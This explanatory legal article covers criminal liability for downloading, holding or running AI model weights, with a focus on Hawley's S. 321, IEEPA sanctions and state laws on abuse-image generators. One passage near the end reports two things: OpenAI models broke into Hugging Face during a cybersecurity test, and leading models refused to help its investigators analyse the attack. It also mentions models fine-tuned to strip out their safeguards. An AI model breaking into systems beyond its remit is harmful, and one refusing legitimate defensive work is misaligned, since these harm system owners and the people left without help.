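# Criminal Penalties for Possessing or Using AI Model Weights

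## What are model weights, and what does it mean to possess or use them?

Criminal penalties for possessing or using AI model weights fall on the person who downloads, keeps or runs an AI model, rather than the company that built it. They are still rare. A US Senate bill of 2025 would punish people who import Chinese AI, and a UK offence of 2026 covers people who possess generators of child sexual abuse images. Most other AI law imposes supply-side liability, meaning duties on those who develop, publish, host or sell a model, rather than user liability, which falls on the person who has or runs it. Whether user liability makes sense depends a good deal on technical facts, including what that person has on their disk.

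### Files of numbers

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers used in that arithmetic. NTIA, the telecommunications agency inside the US Commerce Department, describes them as numerical values that the model has learned in training, from many examples. When training ends, the developer saves the weights to disk. A possession law would apply to those files.

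Model weights are not quite a program, because running a model also requires software that loads the numbers and multiplies them in the right order. That software is mostly free and general-purpose, and the same package can run a harmless model or a forbidden one. The chip maker AMD (2026) counted 497,220 tables of numbers in the weight files of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Together, the tables hold about 2.78 trillion numbers. Engineers call each number a parameter and measure a model's size by how many it has.

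A developer releases an open-weight model by posting its files where anyone may download them, usually on Hugging Face, a website that stores models. "Open weight" is a looser term than "open source". Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's alert for business clients, warns that the files often come with custom licence terms on commercial use, redistribution and building further models. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let people send questions through a website or an API, a connection that other software can use.

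Running a downloaded model takes little skill. vLLM is a widely used free program for running models. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from its makers, gives a single command for running Kimi K3: "vllm serve moonshotai/Kimi-K3", followed by a few settings. If the files are not already on the machine, the program downloads them from Hugging Face to a cache folder. They stay there after the program closes, so someone who only meant to try the model has also acquired a copy of it.

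With a hosted service, the user sends a question to someone else's computer and gets an answer back, but never receives the weights. Kimi K3 is also available this way. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes access through a phone app and through an API, at $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) of fresh input and $15 per million of output. Two people could put the same question to the same model and get much the same answer, even if only one of them had a copy of the weights. In an intermediate arrangement, a person rents a machine from a cloud company and runs their own copy on it.

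The difference matters for oversight because a host can watch for misuse, close accounts and change the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company found that an update had made a hosted model excessively flattering, and it went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody has a reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they have. Taking the files off Hugging Face would not stop them either. NTIA notes that the French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces to one another and no single party is in control. Legislators might look at users largely because a developer cannot shut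 off a model once its weights are out.

### Which models can an ordinary person hold?

The size of the files follows from one line of arithmetic:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama 3 70B, takes up 140 GB. Rounding each parameter to fit into 4 bits reduces the total to 35 GB, according to Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026). This rounding, called quantization, is common and makes the model less accurate, though often not by much.

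| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Roughly what it takes to run the 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 billion | 66 GB | 16.5 GB | One high-end gaming graphics card |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | Two such cards, or a desktop computer with a lot of memory |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with several data-centre chips |
| 3 trillion | 6,000 GB | 1,500 GB | A server with eight of the largest data-centre chips, or more |

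Models in the trillion-parameter row are no longer rare. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported a release of that size in October. Kimi K3 is near the bottom of the table. AMD puts its files at 1.56 TB (1,560 GB), somewhat more than 4 bits per parameter would give, because Moonshot kept some of the parameters at 16 bits. AMD ran the model on eight of its chips with 288 GiB of memory each. According to vLLM, the model barely fits on one server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips and needs at least sixteen of the older B200 chips. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips. The model uses only about 103 billion of its parameters for any one token, but this doesn't reduce the memory a home user needs, because different tokens use different parameters and all of them have to stay loaded.

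Smaller models, by contrast, can run on consumer hardware. Using 2025 data, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The largest models in its comparison had about 33 billion parameters. Epoch adds that the true lag is probably somewhat longer, because developers may tune small models to the tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a more recent comparison, from September, in which the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader on a widely used index of model ability, and the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below.

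Storing a model is far easier than running one. All of Kimi K3 fits on a 2 TB consumer drive and would take about 35 hours to download over a 100-megabit home connection. The 35 GB version of Llama would take under an hour. A person can therefore possess one of the world's most capable open models with no realistic prospect of ever using it.

Using a model without possessing its weights is much more common than possessing weights without using them. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes questions on to many hosts, were open-weight, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. The people sending those questions used open-weight models without holding any weights. Legislators who treat "possess or use" as one idea are likely to misjudge whom their statute covers. A ban on possession alone would miss these users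 but cover someone who stores weights and never runs them, while a ban on use alone would do the opposite.

### Derivative models

People who have a model's weights can change them to make a derivative model. They can train the model further on new data (fine-tuning), or compress it by quantization or by pruning, which removes some of the parameters. They can also merge it with other models by combining their weights. According to NTIA, this typically takes much less knowledge, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. People can also strip out a model's safeguards and pass the altered version on. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned for that purpose.

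Derivatives are a serious problem for a law that forbids a particular model, or models from a particular country. Quantization, for example, rounds the numbers and so changes the contents of the files. A digital fingerprint of the original will not match the compressed copy, although the copy behaves almost identically. The name may also change. On August 14, 2026, eighteen days after the Kimi K3 weights became public, the American company NVIDIA (2026) published its own compressed version on Hugging Face. Moonshot trained the model, but the files carry NVIDIA's name and come under NVIDIA's model agreement, with Moonshot's licence listed as additional information.

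In that case the title still contains the word "Kimi", but other names make a model's origin harder to see. Epoch AI lists a model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose name shows two origins. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by further training a model from Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese firm Alibaba. Epoch AI also lists s1-32B, under the names of Stanford, the University of Washington and two other American organisations. Nothing in that name points to China, yet its makers also started from a Qwen model. Its weights began in China, but its final training and publication took place in the United States. A statute has to settle whether such a model counts as Chinese, and the phrase "developed in China" does not obviously do so.

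Merging makes the problem worse, since a merged model may combine five models, only one of which is forbidden. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times across several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable for harm. Cooley tells companies to look into the history of modified weights before deploying them, "to the extent possible". That qualification suggests that even companies with lawyers can't always trace a model's history, and a student downloading one is unlikely to do better.

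### The people a law could punish

Between the laboratory and the finished answer stand quite a few people and firms. Kimi K3 again serves as the example.

| Role | What they do | Example | Do they hold the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model | Moonshot AI | Yes |
| Publisher | Releases the files to the public | Moonshot AI; NVIDIA for its compressed version | Yes |
| Hosting site | Stores the files for others to download | Hugging Face | Yes, among a vast number of other files |
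| Cloud provider | Rents out the machines | Any company that rents out AI chips | On its disks, but under a customer's control |
| Business deployer | Builds the model into a product or service | NVIDIA's trial service | Yes if it runs its own copy, no if it buys access |
| Downloader | Copies the files to a machine they control | A researcher or hobbyist | Yes |
| Person typing prompts | Asks questions and reads the answers | A subscriber to an app | No, unless they are also the downloader |

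One company can fill several of these roles. NVIDIA (2026) publishes its compressed copy and also runs Kimi K3 as a hosted trial service, with a notice that it neither owns nor developed the model. Hosts like this exist partly because developers cannot meet demand alone, and public weights let other firms serve the remaining users. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled the model because it ran short of computing power.

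Someone who runs a model on a home gaming computer is its downloader, deployer and prompter, with no company in between. Cooley, writing about contracts and compliance, notes that a business running its own copy likewise takes over security, monitoring and content safeguards from the provider. A criminal statute aimed at users would add the risk of prosecution.

### The parts of a criminal offence

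Criminal lawyers take an offence apart into pieces, and the laws in question here differ in nearly every piece.

The conduct is what the accused did, such as importing, downloading, possessing, running or sharing. The object is what they did it to, which might be any AI model from a named country or only a model built for a criminal purpose. The mental element is what the accused must have known or intended. "Knowingly" usually means that they were aware of the relevant facts. In US regulatory crimes, "willfully" usually also means that they knew their conduct was unlawful. Some offences, called strict liability offences, require no mental element. Defences might include having a licence or doing genuine research. The penalty can range from a fine to years in prison.

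These pieces have to be read together. A ban that covers a very broad range of things is less alarming if the prosecution must prove that the accused knew about it. A legislature can more easily justify punishing bare possession when the ban is narrow, such as one on a tool that has no lawful use. The burden of proof also matters, because although the prosecution ordinarily has to prove the conduct and the mental element beyond reasonable doubt, some statutes leave it to the accused to prove a defence.

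A person can commit a possession offence without doing anything, because possession begins when the file arrives and lasts until they get rid of it. Unlike a ban on downloading, a possession offence can therefore apply to people who lawfully downloaded a model years earlier and still have it on the day the law takes effect, unless the statute exempts them or gives them time to delete it.

In common-law countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, possession generally requires control over a thing and some knowledge of it. A person who keeps weights on a rented server in another state can open, copy and delete them, which is normally enough control even without physical access to the server. The cloud company owns the disk but may not know what is on it, and so may lack the knowledge that possession requires. Two people who share a computer may both possess a file, or only one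 may, depending on who knew about it and could access it.

Cached files complicate the knowledge requirement. The person who typed the vLLM command chose to run a model, but may not know that a complete copy is still in a hidden folder. A prosecutor would argue that anyone who starts a download of that size knows they have received something. That argument is persuasive for a terabyte, but much less so for a small model that came inside an app. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the phone, even without a signal. Those farmers hold model weights, though probably few of them would describe it that way.

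Files that people receive without asking for them, in a shared folder or a software update, raise a similar difficulty. The usual answer is that people don't possess files they don't know they have, and that they should get a fair chance to delete them once they find them. Some statutes on illegal images provide a defence for people who never asked for the file and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

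A person may know that they have a file and that it is an AI model, but not that the model was derived from a forbidden one. Someone who downloads s1-32B, for example, sees the names of American universities. Whether that person has committed a crime would depend on whether the statute requires knowledge of the model's origin or only knowledge of the file.

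## Could downloading a Chinese model become a crime in the United States?

It could if Congress passed S. 321, which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced on January 29, 2025. Unlike the main federal bills that came after it, S. 321 would expose people to prison for downloading ordinary, general-purpose models. Congress has taken no action on it since its introduction, and it will lapse in January 2027.

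The bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, has three sets of prohibitions. Section 3 would ban trade in AI with China, and section 4 would ban joint research. Section 5 would ban Americans from knowingly investing in or lending to certain Chinese AI companies, such as those that help develop surveillance. Section 3 is the most relevant to someone who only wants to download a model.

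### The import ban

The bill would ban anyone from importing AI "technology or intellectual property developed or produced in the People's Republic of China", starting 180 days after it became law. A matching provision would ban exports to China. The import ban has no exception for research, private use or material that anyone can get for free. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to write the detailed rules. The clause on civil penalties mentions licences in passing, so the department could perhaps permit some imports, but the bill sets no criteria for granting a licence.

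The ban extends to anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, which easily includes model weights. It also includes memory chips and hard drives made for AI, which the bill lists by name. Intellectual property includes any work under US copyright, so a statistics textbook written in Beijing might count too. The bill's definition of AI covers any software that "uses computation" to "make or aid decisions", such as a spreadsheet. *Hawley Proposes Bill Limiting American and Chinese Interaction on AI*, a client alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, notes that the definition could arguably cover basic search engines. Whether wording this loose is too vague for a criminal statute is a constitutional question.

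A model's origin depends on where people did the work, regardless of the company's nationality. A model from an American company's laboratory in Shanghai would be covered, while one that a Chinese company built entirely in Singapore might not be. It is unclear whether work done in Hong Kong counts. The research chapter expressly treats Hong Kong and Macau as part of China, but that definition applies only "in this chapter", and nothing extends it to the import ban.

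The drafting also shows signs of haste. Section 2 refers the reader to a definition of AI "as added by section 3", but section 4 adds it. The list of hardware includes a "tenor processing unit", presumably a tensor processing unit, a type of AI chip. Judges can disregard such errors, so neither would help a defendant much.

### The penalties

S. 321 takes its penalties for illegal imports from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US statute on exports of dual-use goods. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for that Act, a person who willfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both. The same maximum applies to attempts, conspiracies, and aiding and abetting, so a person who helps others import a model could also face it.

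News coverage focused on the prison term. According to 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*, someone who "knowingly" downloads a Chinese model could get 20 years. But the bill uses the word "willfully", which usually also requires knowing that the conduct is illegal. A person who knows that DeepSeek is Chinese but has never heard of the ban probably hasn't downloaded it willfully. The student who downloads s1-32B and sees only the names of American universities would be safer still, because they don't know the facts that might make the download illegal. A prosecutor would look for someone who had discussed the ban online and then downloaded the model anyway.

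The civil penalty has no such protection and applies to anyone who "violates a prohibition", whatever they knew. The statute sets the maximum at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Open weights usually cost nothing, so the fixed sum would apply. *Penalties*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, gives an inflation-adjusted maximum of $374,474 per violation from January 2025. The department has to give notice and the chance of a hearing before it imposes a fine. It may also take the violator's culpability into account, so an innocent mistake would presumably bring a fine much smaller than the maximum. For most users, though, the civil penalty would be the more realistic danger, because the government wouldn't have to convince a jury.

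### Is a download an importation?

The bill uses the 2018 Act's definition of "export" but does not define "importation". The scope of the ban depends on what "importation" means, and US authorities have taken different views of similar wording.

The best support for counting a download as an import is a customs ruling, *Internet; Importation* (1998). A Pittsburgh company planned to buy software from developers in Eastern Europe or India and receive it over the internet, and it asked whether it would owe duty. US Customs replied that sending the software to the United States "is an importation of merchandise". It relied on the ordinary meaning of "importation", bringing something into a country from outside, and found it irrelevant that no ship was involved. The company owed no duty and had no customs forms to file, but only because electronic transmissions have their own exemption.

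That ruling concerned a business buying goods for resale. A hobbyist downloading free weights is not obviously dealing in merchandise, and a court trying a criminal case would not have to follow a letter from a customs official.

The contrary view draws on *ClearCorrect Operating, L.L.C. v. International Trade Commission* (2015). ClearCorrect made plastic dental aligners, and its affiliate in Pakistan sent digital models of patients' teeth to the United States, where the company printed them. A competitor complained that this infringed its patents, and the International Trade Commission, which can act against unfair imports of "articles", ordered the transmissions to stop. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such cases, reversed the decision, holding that "articles" means "material things". The judges pointed out that the statute provides for seizing goods and turning them away at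 ports, and that nobody can do either to an electronic transmission.

A defendant could argue that Congress also uses "importation" to mean bringing in physical objects, and that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The argument is reasonable but would probably fail. S. 321 bans importing "technology or intellectual property", not "articles", and its definition of technology includes software and cloud-computing services. A ban on importing a cloud service makes little sense if only physical objects can be imported. It would also be odd for a bill prompted by DeepSeek to cover the model on a memory stick but not the same model sent over the internet, which is how nearly everyone obtained it.

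### How the ban would apply to different users

Suppose the bill had become law and a download from abroad counted as an importation. A person who downloaded a Chinese model on day 179, before the ban started, would have done nothing illegal. They could keep and run it on day 181 and for years afterwards, because Section 3 bans bringing a model in but does not ban having one. The 2018 Act makes it an offence to store or use an item with knowledge of an export violation, but S. 321 adopts only that Act's penalties, not its offences.

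If the owner of that lawful copy took a laptop containing the weights to Canada and back, the weights would enter the United States again, this time inside a material thing. Even the narrow reading of "importation" might then apply.

If the same person waits until day 181 and downloads the model from a server in China, they have imported it. They owe a civil penalty whether or not they knew about the ban, and they have committed a crime if they acted willfully. Two people could therefore have identical files, one legally and the other illegally, only because they downloaded them on different dates.

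Someone who downloads a model from a mirror site in the United States has not imported it, since the files are already in the country, though whoever supplied the mirror may have. People who arrange for a friend to bring a model in so that they can copy it may still be guilty of conspiracy, and federal smuggling law can also punish someone who receives merchandise knowing that it entered the country illegally. The bigger problem is that large download sites often send files from whichever server is convenient. A user in Chicago may not know whether the weights came from Virginia or Frankfurt, yet under S. 321 that could decide whether the download was legal.

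The bill has no rule for models with a mixed history, such as NVIDIA's compressed version of Kimi K3. A user who downloads that version from an American server imports nothing, whatever its origin, although NVIDIA may have imported the original. If the file comes from a server abroad, the government has to show that the derivative was "developed or produced" in China. For goods made in several countries, customs law has a test called substantial transformation, which depends on whether the later work produced something with a new name, character or use. The agency has also considered software under this test, as in *Trade Agreements Act; Substantial Transformation; Country of Origin of Software* (2013), a ruling about a set of business applications. Under such a test, a compressed model would probably still be Chinese, but a heavily retrained one might not be.

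Someone who types questions into a copy hosted in the United States faces the least legal risk, because the answers come from a machine in the country. Using DeepSeek's own app is riskier, because installing it may import Chinese software and using it may import a Chinese cloud service. A programmer who pastes their own code into the app is also sending China a copyrighted work that could plausibly help train a model. On a literal reading, this is a banned export, with the same maximum sentence of 20 years.

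### The research chapter

Section 4 of S. 321 would add a new chapter (sections 2741 to 2743) to the federal criminal code. It has no 180-day delay. It applies to "United States persons", which covers companies, universities, citizens and lawful permanent residents.

Section 2742 forbids them to intentionally carry out AI research or development in China, or with an "entity of concern" anywhere. That term includes every university, research laboratory and company organised under Chinese law. The section also forbids intentionally transferring "information relating to research" on AI directly to or from such an entity. An American who emails a draft paper to a co-author at a Chinese university would break it. Someone who downloads a technical report from Moonshot AI's website would quite possibly break it too, since the report is research information that comes directly from a Chinese company.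 Getting the same report from an American archive looks safer because it would not come directly from Moonshot.

This offence must be committed "intentionally". A researcher who meant to send the email could be liable without knowing that a law forbade it, so the offence is easier to prove than a willful import.

An individual who breaks section 2742 would face a fine of up to $1 million, lose any federal licence, contract or grant, and be barred from federal grants and loans for the next five years. Organisations could be fined up to $100 million. The government could also sue for a further civil fine of up to the same amount, plus three times its losses. McGuireWoods says the $100 million fines apply to all of the bill's prohibitions, but in the text they apply only to this chapter. The chapter has no prison term, but the bill classes the offence as an "aggravated felony" in immigration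 law. That category usually leads to deportation, so a green-card holder could be deported for writing a paper with a former classmate.

### Hawley's case and his critics

Hawley argued in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), a statement from his office, that money and data that go to Chinese AI "will ultimately be used against the United States" and that the country should stop subsidising Chinese innovation. The statement says DeepSeek prompted the bill and calls it cheap and "data-harvesting". It also says the bill would stop American companies from doing research with Chinese ones, but doesn't mention that the bill's text covers individuals too.

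This is a reasonable argument about DeepSeek's app, which sends users' questions to the company, but a poor one for punishing someone who runs the weights at home. That person pays the developer nothing and can keep data from reaching China by disconnecting the computer from the internet. To justify a ban on local copies, Hawley would need a different argument, such as that the models are insecure or that wide use makes the country dependent on them.

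The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made such an argument in November, in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The two chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later spent $5 billion to remove it. Models would be harder to remove, the chairmen write, because people can adapt and rename them, and the new versions keep the original's behaviour. That is a serious reason to care about copies, but the committees investigated companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, and the headings of their recommendations do not include prosecuting people who download models. The headings point towards building American alternatives, finding out which models are running and sharing information about threats.

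Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told 404 Media that the bill attacked "the very idea of scientific dialogue" with China, as well as technology trade between the two countries. He warned of "potentially ruinous penalties" for researchers and users. The bill's text supports both points. The research chapter covers ordinary academic contact, and a civil fine of several hundred thousand dollars would ruin most people, even without a prison sentence. According to McGuireWoods, other critics called it unrealistic to separate researchers and companies that already work closely together.

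### What has happened since

S. 321 has not advanced since it was introduced. AIP's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), a tracking page from a physics organisation, lists no cosponsors and no action after the day of introduction. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) shows that the Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee and that nobody has filed an amendment. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. Hawley could reintroduce the text in the next Congress, but it would have a new number and have to go through the legislative process from the start.

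Later federal bills have mostly left private users alone. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on October 1, 2026, would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). It would also stop them from acquiring software built on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 has a similar ban for the Department of Defense. Unlike S. 321, it addresses derivative models, covering those "substantially derived" from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation (training on another model's outputs), quantization or merging. Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). None of these proposals would penalise a private person for downloading a Chinese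 model at home. Zhou expects some indirect effect, however, because companies that sell to the government may give up Chinese models to be safe.

The states have gone further, though for a different reason. Since July 1, 2025, it has been a crime in Tennessee to possess, distribute or produce software "designed for the purpose of creating" sexual material involving minors, according to Tennessee Courts' *Juvenile Legislative Update 2025* (2025). The bill as introduced, *Senate Bill 741 / House Bill 769* (2025), required that the person "knowingly" possess the software. LegiList's *HB 769* (2025) gives the penalty for possession as one to six years in prison. Since August 2026, it has been a crime in Louisiana to use an image of a child with the intent to train a model to produce abuse material, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 211 (SB 110)* (2026). This offence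 applies to the person who trains the model, so someone who only downloads the finished model would have to be charged under another law.

Tennessee's statute is almost the reverse of Hawley's bill. It applies to tools based on their purpose, regardless of origin, and it criminalizes keeping a tool as well as acquiring one. A person in Nashville who downloads Kimi K3 for help with homework does not break it, because Kimi K3 was not designed to make the images the statute covers. Someone who keeps a model fine-tuned to make them could go to prison, even if the model was developed entirely in California.

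## Could US users be punished under laws already in force?

US users almost certainly could not be punished for an ordinary download of a Chinese open-weight model. As of early December 2026, no federal law made it a crime to download, keep or run a model simply because it came from China. However, the law behind most US sanctions might let a president create something like Hawley's ban without a vote in Congress, and it carries the same 20-year maximum sentence. Trade-secret law also already punishes people who knowingly possess stolen trade secrets, which can include model weights.

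### The Entity List

When officials talk about acting against Chinese AI companies, they usually mention the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which Americans may not export controlled items without a licence. The list limits what Americans may send to a company, but not what they may receive from it. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published in July 2026, gets the direction of the restriction wrong when it says a listing "would effectively cut off U.S. access without a license".

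On January 16, 2025, Commerce added Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, and nine related companies to the Entity List. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), they were advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Anyone who wants to send them an item covered by the export rules now needs a licence, which Commerce refuses by default. Yet Zhipu still publishes the weights of its GLM models, and Americans still download them.

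US users may import items from a company on the Entity List because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the list, "does not have jurisdiction over the import of items into the United States", according to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025). BIS adds that a listing does not prohibit purchases from the company, although it advises caution in any dealings. According to BIS's *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020), an American could import a Huawei phone and pay Huawei for it, but could not send it back for repair without a licence.

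Sending code to a model's developer is the equivalent of returning the phone. Suppose a programmer downloads a GLM model, finds a bug in the software that comes with it and emails a fix to Zhipu's engineers. The programmer probably needed a licence to send the email, though not to download the model. If the programmer instead posts the fix on a public website, the export rules probably don't apply, because they mostly don't cover published software. Using Zhipu's own chatbot is riskier than running the weights at home. Someone who pastes an employer's unpublished source code into it is sending software to a listed company, which on a plain reading also requires a licence. As with Hawley's bill, prison would require a willful violation, but a civil fine would not.

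An American company has already used a listed firm's model in an emergency, which the Entity List rules did not prohibit. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that leading American models would not help Hugging Face analyse the attack, because their safeguards could not distinguish its investigators from hackers. The company instead ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

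One export rule can apply to users because it bans storing or using an item with knowledge of an export violation. Hawley's bill leaves out this ban. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate the ban, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology it had no licence to use. A prosecutor might make the same argument about a model that a Chinese company trained on smuggled American chips. The argument would probably fail for open weights, because the ban covers only items subject to the export rules, and published weights generally are not.

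### Sanctions under emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, is much more dangerous for users. Once the President has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, the Act lets him block property in which a foreign person has an interest and prohibit transactions involving it. The Treasury puts many of the people and companies it sanctions under the Act on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List. Americans generally may not buy from, sell to or otherwise deal with anyone on that list.

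Officials sometimes mention the two lists together. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as writing in July that, if Chinese firms' copying amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". A US hobbyist could still download Kimi K3 if Commerce put Moonshot AI on the Entity List, but the same download might be a federal offence if the Treasury put Moonshot on the SDN List. The criminal penalties for a willful violation of IEEPA match those in Hawley's bill. As of January 2025, a civil fine, which again requires no proof of intent, could reach $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction.

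In April 2022 the Treasury imposed full blocking sanctions on Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Sberbank also develops AI and has posted the weights of some of its GigaChat models on Hugging Face. An American who downloads those weights is arguably dealing in a blocked party's property, which the sanctions prohibit. The Treasury isn't known to have pursued anyone for this.

Blocking could also affect people who already have a copy. Hawley's bill would not cover earlier downloads, but sanctions apply to blocked property that Americans already hold when the sanctions take effect. The holder normally has to freeze the property and report it to the Treasury within ten business days. Taken literally, this would require thousands of hobbyists to report their copies. The Treasury would more likely issue a general licence that let people keep or delete them, as it often does when sanctions would disrupt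 many innocent people.

### The exemption for informational materials

A user charged under IEEPA would have a good defence in the 1988 Berman Amendment, which bars the President from using IEEPA to restrict imports of "information or informational materials", even indirectly. Congress passed it in response to the seizure of foreign magazines and books, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Restricting TikTok (Part II)* (2023). In 1994 Congress broadened it to cover any "format or medium of transmission". The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds.

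In 2020, two federal courts relied on IEEPA's exceptions to block President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. Their reasoning concerned the videos and messages that people exchanged through the app, so it doesn't settle whether TikTok's or any other software is informational material. No court has decided whether model weights are informational material.

The first argument for including weights is that the text is broad. Weights are information in the ordinary sense of the word. People can copy them like any other published file, and researchers study them to learn how a model works, much as they would read a technical paper. Congress wrote "including but not limited to" before its list of examples, so the absence of software from the list doesn't rule it out. In a criminal case, the defendant would also get the benefit of any serious doubt.

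However, everything on the list is something people read, watch, look at or listen to. People use weights to make a computer do things and hardly ever read them, so a court might consider them closer to a machine part than a book. The government would also point out that a very broad reading would exempt every computer program, including malware that a sanctioned company sold to American criminals. This objection is serious, but a court could meet it by treating published weights differently from software sold for a particular job.

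Free weights that a developer has already published seem to fit the exemption reasonably well, but a paid account with the developer fits much less well. Treasury regulations have long limited the exemption to works that are complete at the time of the transaction, and have excluded payment for new work. An answer from Kimi K3 doesn't exist until the user asks for it, and the user of Moonshot's API pays the company to produce it. Under sanctions, the person who holds the weights might therefore be safer than the person who only types prompts, which is the reverse of their positions under Hawley's import ban.

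Members of Congress have treated the exemption as an obstacle. The Congressional Research Service found that many of the TikTok bills introduced in 2023 would have removed IEEPA's exceptions. One of the bills, the RESTRICT Act, which never became law, would have avoided the exceptions by creating a separate power to restrict foreign technology. It carried a prison term of up to 20 years, which critics warned could apply to someone who used a VPN (a service that hides a user's location) to reach a banned app. The office of Senator Mark Warner, who sponsored the bill, replied that it was aimed at companies.

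A more recent proposal, Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, deals with AI directly. It would have Commerce identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. These attacks include using fake accounts, or breaking a service's terms, to collect a model's answers and train another model on them. The President could then block all of an identified company's property that comes into "the possession or control of a United States person", and anyone who violated the block would face IEEPA's penalties. Users are not the stated target, but a downloaded copy of the company's model could count as blocked property. The proposal has exceptions for humanitarian aid and intelligence work, but none for informational materials. The Berman Amendment would probably still apply, because Huizenga's text gives the President power "pursuant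 to" IEEPA and doesn't lift that law's limits.

### Tornado Cash

The government has tried to use IEEPA against open-source software once before. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mix users' cryptocurrency to make payments hard to trace. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned it, alleging among other things that North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million. The sanctions covered the addresses of the programs themselves, so an American who sent money through one of them for any reason risked prosecution. One of the users who later sued had wanted to donate to Ukraine anonymously.

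Even then, the Treasury did not forbid people to have the code. Its guidance the following month allowed Americans to copy the source code, put it online, discuss it and teach it, but not to use the programs to carry out a transaction. For AI, a similar approach would permit someone to store weights but perhaps not to run them, although running a model at home doesn't send anything to a sanctioned party.

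Six users challenged the sanctions, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. IEEPA allows the President to block property, and the judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own. They found that nobody owned Tornado Cash's core programs, because the developers had permanently given up the ability to change or remove them and no one could stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

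A person who downloads a Chinese model could use part of this argument, because Moonshot has no control over the copies of Kimi K3 on other people's machines. But Moonshot has kept more rights than Tornado Cash's developers did. Open weights normally come with a licence, and the House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that can demand payment from some users is still claiming ownership. Copyright may not protect weights, since a computer produces the numbers, but IEEPA applies to "any interest" of a foreign person, which is an easy test to meet. *Van Loon* would therefore help a defendant less than the Berman Amendment would.

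### Bans aimed at suppliers

When the US government has banned popular foreign software, it has mostly not penalized users. In June 2024, the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans. Other companies could no longer resell the software or build it into their products, and from late September Kaspersky could not send updates to existing customers. But Commerce said that people who kept using the software would face no legal penalties, though they would do so at their own risk.

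Commerce could have tried to ban use of the antivirus software as well. It acted under a 2019 executive order on the technology supply chain, which covers the "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of foreign technology. But Commerce had little reason to ban use, since antivirus software becomes much less useful without updates and most customers would eventually replace it. An open-weight model keeps running without its developer's help, so cutting off the supplier would leave existing copies as useful as before.

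The supply-chain order relies on IEEPA, so IEEPA's exceptions limit it too. If Commerce used the order to ban people from downloading Kimi K3, a court would have to decide whether the weights fell under the exception for informational materials. Antivirus software provided little test of that question.

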